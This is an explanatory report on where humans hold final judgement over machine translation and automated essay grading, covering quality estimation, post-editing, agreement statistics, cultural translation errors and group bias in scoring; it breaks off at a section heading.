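# Human final judgement and responsibility in automated translation and grading

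## How automated translation and grading work, and where a person decides

Machine translation uses software to translate text from one language into another. Automated scoring uses software to mark written or spoken answers. Researchers have worked on both since the middle of the twentieth century, and both are now used where mistakes can have serious consequences, such as in hospital letters, asylum papers, and language tests for university admission.

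In both translation and grading, a bad result often looks like a good one. A translation of a doctor's message to a patient can be perfectly grammatical and mean the opposite of what the doctor wrote. A mark of 14 out of 20 looks the same whether or not the marking was sound. This is why people dispute whether a person must make the final decision, and who is responsible if it is wrong. Much of that dispute depends on at which points someone can still change the machine's output, and what that person sees on the screen at the time.

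### Translation

Neural machine translation uses a network trained on millions of sentences paired with their translations. The network converts the source sentence into numbers, then produces the translation a piece at a time, each piece being a likely continuation given the source and the pieces already produced. This method favours sentences that sound right, but it doesn't check them against facts such as a patient's actual prescription. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind ChatGPT, also produces text piece by piece, but it is trained on general text and translates when a user asks it to. It can take in a whole document, along with instructions such as "address the reader formally".

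LLMs now dominate WMT, the field's yearly competition. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 entries used them, and that human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. The organisers deliberately picked kinds of text that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, such as news, fiction and social media, so we can infer little from this about discharge letters. Automatic checking also calls for caution, because the system that came first in nearly every language pair on automatic scores did considerably worse with human judges.

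Some recent systems include a step that selects between candidate translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a pool of candidates for each segment of text. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner, with no person involved in the choice.

Organisations use machine output in four main ways. The cheapest is to send it out unedited. This is probably more common in public services than managers realise. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 2,520 UK public-service professionals in which 33% had used machine translation at work, often through public tools on their own devices and mostly without training. Someone who cannot read the target language cannot correct the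 output and can only decide whether to send it. In one experiment the paper describes, translating the output back into the original language as a check raised users' confidence without improving the text they produced.

Another arrangement puts quality estimation between the machine and the reader. Quality estimation is software that predicts how good a translation is without a human version to compare it with. Typically it scores each segment (roughly, a sentence), and someone picks a cut-off. Segments at or below the cut-off go to a reviewer, and the rest go out as they are. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) gives a toy example of ten segments, six of which contain an error, scored from 0 (worst) to 100. With a cut-off of 93, the reviewer gets three segments and four faulty ones go out. At 95, the reviewer gets six and three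 faulty ones go out. At 99, the reviewer gets eight, and one faulty segment still goes out because it has a perfect score of 100. These counts assume that the reviewer catches every error in the segments they see.

Garland and Berger measured how well quality estimators separate good segments from bad, using the probability that a faulty segment gets a worse score than a sound one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For Chinese into English, one of the better estimators reached 0.81 on the output of a low-ranked translation system but only 0.72 on that of the top-ranked one. English into German showed a similar drop. The data come from 2023 and rest on a single set of human ratings, so the exact figures are dated, but the trend is worrying because the errors that remain seem to get harder for software to find as translation systems improve.

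A low score doesn't guarantee that a person will read the translation. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of ways to divide work between models, describes systems that send weak segments to a more capable model for repair. A hospital that buys "quality-checked" translation would need to ask whether a person or a model does the checking.

The remaining two arrangements are forms of post-editing, in which a person compares the output with the source text and corrects it. In light post-editing, the editor fixes whatever would mislead or confuse the reader and leaves clumsy wording alone. In full post-editing, the result should be as good as a human translation. ISO 18587, the international standard for post-editing, makes the same distinction. The editor can change any word in both cases, but the instructions for a light edit might allow an over-familiar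 form of address to stand as a matter of style. Some editing tools also highlight words that may be wrong. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested such highlights with 42 professional post-editors and found only modest differences between those made by people and those made by software. How much the highlights helped depended on the kind of text, the language and the editor's speed.

### One hospital letter

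In an invented example, a doctor writes to a patient who reads Polish: "Do not restart your blood thinner until after Thursday's blood test." The automated translation is in smooth, polite Polish, but the patient reads an instruction to restart the blood thinner before the test.

The doctor sees the patient's chart and the English letter, and can reword the English before anyone translates it. A ward clerk then runs the letter through the hospital's tool. If the hospital uses raw output, the clerk sees both the English and the Polish but can read only the English. The clerk can hold the letter back or ask a Polish-speaking colleague, but has no particular reason to do either because the output looks fine.

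With quality estimation, a manager who chose the cut-off months ago may have the most influence over this sentence. That manager saw error rates for a sample of old letters but never sees this letter. If the sentence scores above the cut-off, it goes out without review; otherwise, a translator sees the English and the Polish and can correct it, perhaps without seeing the rest of the letter.

A full post-editor checks the whole letter against the English and can change any of it. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which someone who knows both languages is supposed to bring every sentence up to the standard of a human translation. A light post-editor should also catch this error, since it would mislead the reader. But the full post-editor doesn't have the patient's chart, so if the doctor had typed the wrong day, the Polish would repeat it unless the editor happened to question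 it and rang the ward.

The clerk then sends the Polish letter under the name of a doctor who can't read it. The patient sees only the Polish version and will act on it.

### Grading

In the 1960s, the American researcher Ellis Page predicted examiners' essay marks from surface properties such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025), in *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System*, count this as the start of automated essay scoring. Modern feature-based engines use a more refined version of the same method. Their designers choose measurable features of the text, and a statistical procedure finds the weights that bring the engine's marks closest to human examiners' marks.

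Other developers don't choose the features themselves. They train a neural network on human-marked answers to find patterns that predict the marks, or they train an existing LLM further on marked answers (fine-tuning). The newest approach, in which the user gives an LLM the mark scheme and the student's answer and asks for a mark, needs no marked answers. This is attractive in England, where exam boards write new questions for each session and so rarely have old answers to train on.

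The differences matter for anyone who has to check the result. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published in January 2026 by Ofqual, England's exams regulator, compares the types in a table. One row covers the construct, which is the ability the test is meant to measure, such as written argument.

| | Feature-based engine | Network trained on marked answers | LLM fine-tuned on marked answers | Prompted LLM |
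|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can experts fully trace how a mark arose? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Do the builders control the training data? | Fully | Fully | Only the fine-tuning data | No |
| Do marks rest on features relevant to the construct? | Designers control this | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation |

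Each type of grading system relies on human judgement. In a feature-based engine, that judgement comes from the choice of features and the examiners' marks. In a trained network it comes only from the marks, and in a prompted LLM only from the mark scheme and the wording of the request. Williamson argues that none of these systems exercises academic judgement itself, whatever marks it produces.

Some of the table's entries are less certain than they appear. Plasencia-Calaña (2025), in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, notes that users can make an LLM's marks much more consistent by turning down a setting that controls randomness. She also found trained models more accurate than a prompted LLM, but the LLM was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the gap may not have lasted.

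Real products also fall into more than one column. LANGUAGECERT, a company that sells English tests, first screens out scripts that its software can't sensibly analyse, such as those with fewer than 85 different words. The software then computes features such as sentence length and vocabulary range, and adds numerical representations of the text from a fine-tuned language model. A statistical model uses all of these to predict a mark for each criterion. Coniam and colleagues say that the designers kept the hand-picked features partly because people can interpret them, though the language model's contribution usually affects the mark more.

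### What job the scoring system has

The same marking software can have very different amounts of power over the final mark. As the sole marker, it determines the mark alone, which Ofqual (2024) does not allow for the qualifications it regulates. As the primary marker, it marks the answers and people mark some or all of them again. As a second marker, it produces a mark that the exam board averages with an examiner's. It can also be used only to check the quality of human marking. Its mark then never counts, but if it differs greatly from the examiner's, the script goes to another examiner or the first examiner goes back for training.

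Williamson describes the problems with each approach. If a person reviews every machine mark, the board saves nothing, and the reviewer may be swayed by the mark already on the screen (anchoring). If people check only a sample and find a bad mark that nobody can explain, the board has to decide whether to re-mark everything. Having the examiner and the machine mark separately avoids anchoring, but someone still has to decide between the two marks.

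Boards can also let the machine mark the easy answers and pass the doubtful ones to a person, as quality estimation does in translation. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* praises a project of this kind with over 91% agreement with benchmark marks, though the association is a trade body and doesn't name the project. The method needs a trustworthy measure of how uncertain each mark is, which LLMs typically don't supply, according to Plasencia-Calaña.

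### What agreement figures mean

Developers usually defend a scoring system by showing that it agrees with human examiners, and the usual statistic is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It takes the gap between the two marks on each essay and squares it, so that a gap of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Then it compares the average with what would happen if someone shuffled the machine's marks among the essays at random:

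QWK = 1 − (average squared gap) ÷ (average squared gap after shuffling)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than the shuffle gives 0.

Suppose an examiner gives five essays the marks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Machine A gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Its average squared gap is 0.2, the shuffled figure is 3.4, and its QWK is 0.94. Machine B gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1. Its average squared gap is 3.2, the shuffled figure is 4, and its QWK is 0.20. Both machines matched the examiner on four essays out of five, but B's QWK is much lower because it was four marks off on the fifth essay, while A was only one mark off.

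Suppose the five essays are 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words long. A program that awards one mark per hundred words would score a perfect 1 while measuring only length. Agreement therefore doesn't show that the marks reflect the construct. The example is extreme, but Williamson points out that designers can bring a model's marks closer to the examiners' by including irrelevant features such as length. Students who know how the software works can then write to suit it, and any agreement figure calculated before they knew is out of date.

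Human marks are also an unreliable standard, as are human judgements of translation quality. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that agreement varied substantially between language pairs and types of text, for both human annotators and LLMs. Disagreements between human examiners tend to be idiosyncratic, with one harsh and another lenient, but a machine's departures from human marks can be systematic, in which case they affect the same kind of student every time.

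A high correlation between machine and human marks can hide differences in the marks themselves. On 2,394 candidates, Coniam and colleagues found a high rank correlation, 0.87, between their company's software and its finalised human marks. But rank correlation measures only how similarly the two order the candidates. On the first task, the human marks ran from 1 to the maximum of 32, while the machine's ran from 4 to 28, so any candidate who got full marks from the examiners would have got at least four fewer from the machine.

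### One school essay

When a sixteen-year-old in England handwrites an English essay in an exam, the exam board currently scans it and an examiner marks it on screen against the mark scheme. The examiner has the authority to award any mark the scheme allows. Williamson notes that a second marker is unlikely to see the script unless the board picks it for a quality check or investigates it after results come out.

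Suppose the board adds a scoring system as a quality check. Software must first turn the handwriting into text, and LLM-based transcription sometimes "corrects" apparent mistakes. Unless someone compares the transcript with the scan, the machine may mark a text that differs from what the student wrote. Say it gives 12 where the examiner gave 19, and the gap is wide enough to trigger a review. A senior examiner then opens the scan and decides the mark, seeing both earlier marks or neither, depending on how the board has set up the screen. If the machine had given 18, there would have been no review and the examiner's 19 would have stood.

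If the machine were the primary marker and people checked only a sample, a student whose essay fell outside the sample would get a mark without anyone having read the essay. Staff would monitor average marks and other statistics and could stop a whole batch if something looked odd, but nothing would prompt them to change that student's mark.

After results day, the student can still ask for a second human review. Sky News (2026) reports in *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* that Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs such a review would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. He also said that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. For three of the four types of system in the table above, even an expert could not fully trace the reason.

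## When a translation misrepresents cultural meaning

Anyone who reads English and Polish could compare the two versions of the hospital letter and see that "do not restart" had become "restart". Other errors are harder to find because the checker also has to know how people in a particular culture live and talk. For example, a Chinese sentence about a woman playing the pipa, a kind of lute, can be translated as a woman playing the banjo. The English is fluent and both are string instruments, but the reader imagines the wrong music and probably the wrong country.

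The pipa is a culture-specific item, a word, idiom, custom, institution or form of address whose meaning depends on knowledge shared within one culture. A translation misrepresents cultural meaning when a reader who relies on it would form a false belief about something the original's readers understood from that shared knowledge. The belief might be about an object, what a saying means, or how much respect one person is showing another.

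A plain mistranslation, like the one in the hospital letter, involves no such knowledge. A stylistic loss makes the text duller but does not mislead the reader. *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a translation can either lose style or misrepresent cultural meaning, a New York cheese shop's Valentine's Day email with the subject line "Will you brie mine?" A translator who writes the equivalent of "Will you be mine?" loses the joke but keeps the romantic invitation. The language models in the study often wrote "be my cheese", which loses both.

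A legitimate adaptation changes the words so that the reader still understands the text correctly. The Chinese counterpart of "speak of the devil" names Cao Cao, a warlord who died in AD 220. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives "speak of the devil" as a good translation of it. It is good in a novel but would be bad in a book about Chinese proverbs, whose readers want to know about the warlord. Whether a change misleads therefore depends on what the reader will use the text for, which is rarely clear from the source sentence.

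### Seven types of error

*From Words to Worlds* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts cultural errors into seven types. In the table below, the examples with Cao Cao, the pipa and *niangjia* come from Yuan and colleagues, and the other four are invented.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The phrase disappears | "He's a *guanxihu* in the accounts office" (he got the job through connections) becomes "He works in the accounts office" |
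| Literalization | The words survive but their conventional sense doesn't | "Speaking of Cao Cao, Cao Cao arrives" |
| Sense error | The translation picks the wrong meaning or the wrong thing | An English "public school", which charges fees, becomes a state school |
| Neutralization | A general expression replaces a specific one | *Niangjia*, a married woman's birth family, becomes "her family" |
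| Mis-substitution | A misleading local counterpart replaces the original | The pipa becomes a banjo |
| Pragmatic shift | The politeness or the relationship changes | A hospital addresses an elderly Polish patient with the familiar *ty* |
| Over-interpretation | The translation adds an explanation or judgement | "She fasts in Ramadan" becomes "She is a strict Muslim and fasts in Ramadan" |

The seven types belong to CulT-Eval, a test set of 7,959 Chinese sentences with English translations, which Han and colleagues took from literature, film subtitles, news and official publicity. When a phrase has several errors, they count only the type that comes first in their order, which runs from omission to over-interpretation. For example, if a translation drops a title and so makes a remark sound rude, they record the omission but not the rudeness. The order reflects how much of the cultural meaning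 the translation conveys, not how much harm the error does. In a letter of complaint, the rudeness might matter most.

Omission and neutralization mislead only when the missing detail would have changed what the reader believed, so some errors in the table don't misrepresent anything. For example, "her family" is true of a woman's parents, and in many sentences it would mislead no one.

Translators can avoid neutralization by explaining, but then they risk over-interpretation. Han and colleagues' scoring method rewards a short gloss such as "*kang*, a heated brick bed", even though it counts background information that goes beyond the source as an error. A workable rule is that translators may add what the original's readers already knew. The *kang* gloss follows this rule because any Chinese reader knows that a *kang* is a heated bed. Adding that a woman who fasts is strict would break it,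 because readers of the original couldn't tell that from her fasting alone.

### Three hard cases

Korean speakers show respect partly through verb endings that have no English equivalent. Suppose an employee complains to a tribunal about her manager's messages. He wrote to her politely for months, then in one message switched to the endings that adults use with children. The English translation uses "you" throughout. Every sentence is accurate, but the translation misrepresents the message because the tribunal can't see the insult that the complaint is about. The same loss would be harmless in a delivery notice. A translator could add "[switches to familiar form]", which tells the tribunal what any Korean reader would have noticed. Adding "[becomes abusive]" would go too far, since it is for the tribunal to decide whether the message was abusive.

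Replacing a proverb with a local one can be either an adaptation or an error. Chinese speakers describe themselves as the slow bird that has to set off early, a modest way to say that they make up in effort for what they lack in talent. One translation in Yuan and colleagues' study turned this into "the early bird", which is about the rewards of promptness and contains no modesty. If a student used the Chinese saying in an application, this translation would give the English reader a slightly wrong idea of the student. "Speak of the devil" works as a translation of the Chinese proverb about Cao Cao, because people say both in the same situation and mean the same thing.

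Mistranslating a kinship term in a legal statement can do more damage than mistranslating a proverb, although kinship terms look easier to translate. In an invented example, a witness says, "After he hit her, she went back to her *niangjia*." If this is translated as "she went back to her family", an English reader may think of her husband and children and conclude that she returned to the man who hit her. The original says that she left him. This error is neutralization, apparently one of the milder errors in the table, but here it reverses a fact that the case may depend on. "She went back to her parents' home" would have avoided it.

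Sometimes a translator can't tell from the text which relative a kinship term refers to. Hindi speakers often call a male cousin *bhai*, which dictionaries translate as "brother". Suppose an asylum applicant mentions her *bhai* in an interview, but her application form lists no brothers. If the translation says "my brother", an official who compares the documents will see a contradiction that the applicant never made. The translator needs to ask her which relative she meant or, failing that, keep the word and note that it can mean a brother or a male cousin, whereas a tool that only returns a translation does neither.

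### How often current systems fail

Van Doren and colleagues had seven language models translate five English marketing emails into 15 languages. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 and the much smaller Aya Expanse 8B. Five native speakers of each language read the English and the translation, then scored the whole email and 25 marked phrases from 0 to 3. A 0 meant a failure bad enough to confuse or offend the customer. A 1 meant noticeable errors with the main idea intact, a 2 meant the company could use the text without embarrassment, and a 3 meant the translation was close to perfect.

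Holiday names averaged 2.20 and other cultural concepts 2.19, but idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45. Whole emails averaged 1.68. GPT-5 did best, at 2.10, and Aya Expanse did worst, at 1.09.

The two higher figures probably overstate the models' ability. One of the four "holidays" was the discount code NYE2026, and the thirteen "cultural concepts" included easy items such as "birthday present" and "Happy Birthday" along with harder ones such as "koozies" (foam sleeves that keep drinks cold). The idiom figure may also be too high because it leaves out phrases that a model kept in English, which happened most often with idioms. A Mexican customer who finds "the cat's pajamas" in a Spanish email isn't much better off than one who finds a bad translation of it. The sample was also small, with only four idioms. The pun score hardly matters for a hospital or an asylum office, but people do use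 idioms when they describe pain or fear.

The raters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.45 overall and only 0.31 on puns. An average of 1.65 could come from many middling translations or from a mix of good and very bad ones, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to check the output.

Yuan and colleagues tested translation systems on CanMT, their set of 1,470 sentences from classic novels such as *Anna Karenina* and *Don Quixote*, in 12 directions between Chinese, English, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. GPT-5-nano, a small language model, scored each translation from 1 to 7 on five qualities, using a professional translation for comparison. One of these qualities, contextual accuracy, measures whether a culture-specific item keeps the author's intended meaning. Grok-4.1 had the highest average across all five qualities,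 5.18, while Google Translate averaged 4.50. In the scoring guide, a 5 for contextual accuracy means that the translation mostly captures the item but leaves room for improvement.

Geographical and ecological terms averaged 5.03 for contextual accuracy, while idioms and similar expressions averaged 4.39. The ranking was much the same for the emails, which had human raters and mostly different languages, so it seems more trustworthy than either set of scores. Idioms are harder to translate than names, presumably because names often have an established translation.

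Models also mistranslated items even when they seemed able to recognise the right translation. Yuan and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions that asked a model to pick the best of four translations of an item. When Qwen2.5-72B, a large Chinese model, got every question about a sentence right, its translation of that sentence averaged 5.11 for contextual accuracy, against 4.52 otherwise. But in what the researchers call a "non-negligible proportion" of cases, a model picked the right answer and still translated badly. Some of this may be an artefact of the test, since guessing gives the right answer a quarter of the time, and recognising a good translation is easier than producing one. Either way, if a clerk asks a chatbot what *niangjia* means and gets a perfect answer, that is only weak evidence that the chatbot will translate the word properly in its next letter.

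Running the translation again often doesn't help. Yuan and colleagues generated two more versions of each of the lowest-scoring translations from five strong models, and a substantial share scored 3 or less all three times. Better instructions can improve naturalness but reduce accuracy. When they told GPT-4o to put naturalness and cultural fit first, its average naturalness score rose from 4.61 to 4.94, but its average score for fidelity to the source fell from 5.10 to 4.94. That loss of fidelity might be acceptable in a novel but not in a witness statement.

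Neither study gives an error rate for official documents. CanMT consists of single sentences, so a model can't use the previous page to work out who someone's relatives are, which probably makes the scores too low. But the models' training data may well have included these famous novels and their published translations, which would make the scores too high. CulT-Eval includes official publicity, but Han and colleagues' preprint leaves its tables of model scores blank. A chart in it shows how often each of six systems got the cultural phrase right, but combines official texts with novels and subtitles. The preprint's results on software that checks translations are more useful.

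### Why software misses these errors

BLEU, the oldest of the common automatic measures, counts how many words and short runs of words a translation shares with a human one, called the reference. Suppose the reference is "She went back to her parents' home after the funeral." The machine translation "She went back to her husband's home after the funeral" names the wrong home, but nine of its ten words match the reference. BLEU scores it much higher than "Once the burial was over, she returned to her mother and father," which is correct but has only four matching words out of twelve.

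COMET, a newer measure, is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It uses the source, the translation and the reference to predict the rating a person would give. This lets it recognise paraphrases, but it still produces one score for the whole sentence. In CulT-Eval, the cultural phrase makes up only about a sixth of the average Chinese sentence, so a translation can get the phrase wrong even if the rest of the sentence is correct.

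Han and colleagues compared BLEU and COMET scores with human verdicts on whether each cultural phrase was translated correctly. The correlation was 0.30 for BLEU and 0.45 for COMET. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a measure accounts for, which is about 9% for BLEU and 20% for COMET. These figures make both measures look a little worse than they are, because a score on a continuous scale can't match a yes-or-no verdict perfectly.

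The result for MetricX-QE may matter most in practice, because it estimates quality without a reference translation. Its correlation was 0.25, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. A hospital that sends only low-scoring segments to a translator would have little reason to expect those segments to include the ones with cultural errors.

All four measures that Han and colleagues examined in this way, including BLEU and COMET, responded to omission, where words are missing. None responded to literalization or over-interpretation, and COMET responded only partly to neutralization. The errors they missed are those in which the translation still resembles the reference.

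Some of the human verdicts are open to dispute. One Chinese phrase describes a person who "eats soft but not hard". The reference translation is "amenable to coaxing but not coercion", and a machine wrote that the person responds "better to persuasion than force". COMET gave the machine's version a high score, 0.83, but Han and colleagues count it as an error. They are strictly right, because the person in the original doesn't give in to force at all, but most English readers would still get the right idea. If many of the verdicts were this strict, the low correlations would partly reflect the judges' standards.

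Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5-nano with and without a professional translation for comparison. The model gave "the early bird" 7 out of 7 for cultural adaptation without the professional translation, but 4 with it. On a different quality, the score for translating *niangjia* as "her family" fell from 6 to 3, as did the score for a translation that turned the Chinese *li*, about half a kilometre, into miles. These are hand-picked cases, and over the whole sample the professional translation improved agreement with human raters only slightly. But an office that uses machine translation has no professional translation to give the model.

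Larger models also miss many of these errors. In *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh looked for cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 answers that language models wrote to everyday requests, such as for a story or advice. Two models also looked for errors, and an error found by a model counted only if two people confirmed it. The researchers then asked a range of models to find the 7,470 errors on the final list. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55%, and more than half of the passages it flagged were not on the list. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted themselves. The models did worst where an answer left out necessary cultural context. Even the six best found only 19% to 31% of those errors.

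These were original answers, not translations. A judge who can compare a translation with its source should find some errors more easily, but the comparison wouldn't always help. One answer in *JuICE* used jasmine as a pleasant city smell in a story set in Indonesia, where people associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. If a translator translated an English sentence about jasmine into perfect Indonesian, it would still bring funerals to mind, and a judge comparing the two texts would find nothing wrong.

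Explaining the phrase does seem to help. Han and colleagues built a measure in which a language model judges the translation using a human annotator's one-sentence note on what the cultural phrase means. Its correlation with the human verdicts was 0.68. In a separate test on one model's translations, removing the notes cut the correlation from 0.88 to 0.62, whereas removing the reference translations cut it only to 0.85. This suggests that the judging model mainly lacked knowledge of the culture, and that a reference helps when it happens to supply that knowledge. However, somebody who knows the culture has to write the notes first. A publisher could do that for a list of recurring terms, but an asylum office can't know in advance which sayings an applicant will use.

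### Newer systems, smaller languages and human translators

There is good evidence that systems have improved. Among dedicated translation models tested on CanMT, NLLB-200 from 2022 averaged 3.10 out of 7 and Seed-X from 2025 averaged 4.76. Bigger models also do better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average rose from 4.10 for the smallest model to 4.91 for the largest. Letting a model reason before it translates added 0.09 to 0.18 points.

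The gains look smaller among stronger models. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the next generation, the average score rose by 0.22 for the models with 14 billion parameters but by only 0.05 for those with 32 billion. GPT-4, from 2023, averaged 5.14, close to the highest average, Grok-4.1's 5.18. Cultural translation may have improved that slowly, or GPT-5-nano may be too weak a judge to tell two good translations apart. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so today's best systems could well do better than these scores suggest.

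All five languages in CanMT have a huge written literature. Van Doren and colleagues tested translations of emails into a wider range of languages. The weakest model, Aya Expanse, averaged only 0.15 out of 3 in Urdu, 0.16 in Swahili and 0.32 in Afrikaans, so most of its emails in those languages would have confused or annoyed the customer. For individual phrases, however, Swahili scored almost the same as Spanish after adjusting for the model and the type of phrase, and Taiwanese Mandarin did significantly better than both. The choice of model and the type of phrase mattered more than the language, which is mildly encouraging for speakers of smaller languages if their hospital buys a good system, but not if it picks a small, cheap one.

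Human translators get cultural meaning wrong too, but these studies don't show how often. Van Doren and colleagues had no human translations of their emails for comparison, and it isn't clear that any translator could reproduce the pun in "Will you brie mine?" in Korean. Yuan and colleagues used professional translations as the standard, so their test would usually penalize a machine for avoiding a human translator's mistake.

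Such mistakes seem common enough to matter. To build CulT-Eval, Han and colleagues had to discard sentences whose published English translation missed the meaning of the cultural phrase or just spelled out the Chinese sounds, though they don't report how many. One translation they kept and used as an illustration says a man "promptly retracted from the wrong path", which an English speaker would not say. Human translations also often did not rank in the top group in the WMT25 competition.

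Experts also disagree about which translation is better. Yuan and colleagues had two professional bilinguals score the same 100 translations in each language direction. Their level of agreement implies that, ignoring ties, they would rank two of those translations picked at random in the same order only about 70 to 75% of the time.

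## When a grade misjudges culturally marked writing

Like a translator, an examiner can lack knowledge that the writer took for granted. Suppose a student writes, in a story about her childhood, "My grandmother be singing when she cook." In African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States speak, "be singing" means that the grandmother usually sings, while "is singing" would mean that she is singing now. An examiner who doesn't know this sees two mistakes and takes off a point. Someone can compare a bad translation with the original, but a grade doesn't show why the examiner took off a point.

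*Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that people who aren't Black often judge this variety to be inferior to the English of white Americans. But whether the deduction is wrong depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure storytelling, two students who tell equally good stories now have different marks because of their verb forms. Differences in marks that come from something the test isn't meant to measure are called construct-irrelevant variance. If the test is meant to measure command of standard written English, the same deduction is fair. An examiner who takes a mark off everybody is harsh but doesn't add variance, because the differences between students stay the same.

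Other kinds of cultural marking can lower a grade in the same way. A Spanish speaker might write "the teacher explained me the reaction" in a chemistry exam, where the Spanish phrasing is irrelevant to the chemistry. Unfamiliar references are another risk. *A Latent Dirichlet Allocation approach to understanding students’ perceptions* includes complaints from students about *MI Write*, a program that scores school writing. One student believed that the program lowered the whole mark because it scored the names of characters poorly. The student may have been wrong about the cause, but a program that treats unknown words as spelling mistakes would have this effect.

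A gap in marks between groups doesn't prove that the marking is biased. If one school teaches students to plan an essay and another doesn't, their essays will differ in quality, and accurate marks will differ too.

### Where the line falls

A grader can check whether a grade misjudges culturally marked writing by imagining that only the culturally marked feature changed, while everything the mark scheme rewards stayed the same, and asking whether the grade should change.

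Dialect in a narrative essay is difficult to grade because using it can be a skill. If a character such as a grandmother speaks it in dialogue, it helps to characterise her, and under a scheme that gives marks for "voice" it should, if anything, earn marks. If the narrator uses it and the scheme has a separate line for standard grammar, the examiner can fairly take marks off under that line. It becomes unfair when the examiner also gives lower marks for ideas and organisation because the essay "reads badly". The student then loses marks three times for one feature, and two of those deductions have no basis in the scheme.

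An indirect argument in an English proficiency test can be harder to grade fairly. Suppose a candidate is asked whether cities should ban cars. She describes the traffic, then the shopkeepers who depend on drivers, then her uncle's asthma, and gives her opinion only in the last line. An examiner who expects it in the first paragraph writes "no clear position". If the marking scheme asks only for a clear position, she has met the requirement and the deduction is construct-irrelevant. If it asks for a position in the introduction, because university tutors expect one there, the deduction is fair, provided that candidates knew. Such a test measures familiarity with one academic culture as well as English, which a university may well want. But an essay that never reaches a position fails under either scheme, and an examiner shouldn't supply one out of respect for a supposed national style.

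A language model's mark probably also deserves the least trust here. Alghamdi and Alghizzi (2026) reviewed 52 studies of second-language assessment in *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*. They describe closer agreement between models and expert markers on grammar and vocabulary than on rhetoric or on how well language suits the situation.

A Nigerian student argues that young people should take advice from the old, and offers as evidence the saying that an elder sees sitting down what a child can't see from the top of a tree. The examiner can compare this with a familiar saying used the same way, such as "look before you leap" in an essay about caution. If the examiner would accept the English proverb as support but marks the Nigerian one as irrelevant, the difference comes from the examiner's own upbringing. If the marking scheme requires facts or examples and the examiner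 would reject both proverbs, the deduction is fair.

### Measuring bias between groups

These judgements concern one essay at a time. To find out whether a scoring system treats groups differently, researchers usually start with the raw difference for each group, which is the machine's average mark minus the human average. They then check whether this difference varies between groups.

The raw difference can suggest bias against the wrong group. In an invented example, examiners and two machines give 200 essays marks out of 6. Suppose for now that the examiners are always right, so the human mark is the essay's true score. Group A has 50 essays worth 4 and 50 worth 6. Group B has 50 worth 2 and 50 worth 4. Machine 1 halves the true score and adds one, which narrows the range of marks but treats the groups alike. Machine 2 does the same, except that it gives group B's better essays 2 instead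 of 3 because the students write in a dialect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average human mark | 5 | 3 |
| Machine 1, average mark | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Machine 1, raw difference | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Machine 1, mark for an essay worth 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine 2, average mark | 3.5 | 2 |
| Machine 2, raw difference | −1.5 | −1 |
| Machine 2, mark for an essay worth 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the comparison between writers of equal true score shows that Machine 1 is unbiased and Machine 2 is biased against group B. The raw difference makes both machines look biased against group A.

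Examiners are not always right, so an essay's true score is usually defined as the average mark it would get from a very large number of trained examiners. Researchers have to estimate that score, and using the examiner's mark as the estimate makes comparisons misleading when the groups have different averages. An essay that got 4 in a group averaging 5 is more likely to have met a harsh examiner than one that got 4 in a group averaging 3. Suppose that 80% of the variation in marks within each group reflects real differences in quality and the rest is luck. The best estimate of an essay's true score is then the group average plus 0.8 times the distance of its mark from that average, which gives 4.2 for the first essay and 3.8 for the second. Machine 1 would give them 3.1 and 2.9, so a researcher who compared essays with equal human marks would find a gap of 0.2 between the groups even though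 the machine has no bias.

Published studies report these comparisons in several forms. *Machines Imitating Humans*, by Nesbitt and Quesen, describes the standardized mean difference, which divides the difference between the machine and human averages by the spread (standard deviation) of the marks. Under their example limit of 0.10, on an exam with a standard deviation of 10 marks, the machine's average for any group could differ from the human average by no more than one mark.

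In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) use two measures that roughly match the two comparisons in the table. The overall score difference is the share of the variation in the machine's errors that group membership explains. The conditional score difference is the share it explains after allowing for each essay's human mark. Plasencia-Calaña prefers equalized odds, which requires that students in every group be equally likely to receive a given score when they deserve it, and equally likely to receive it by mistake when they don't.

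### Results up to 2024

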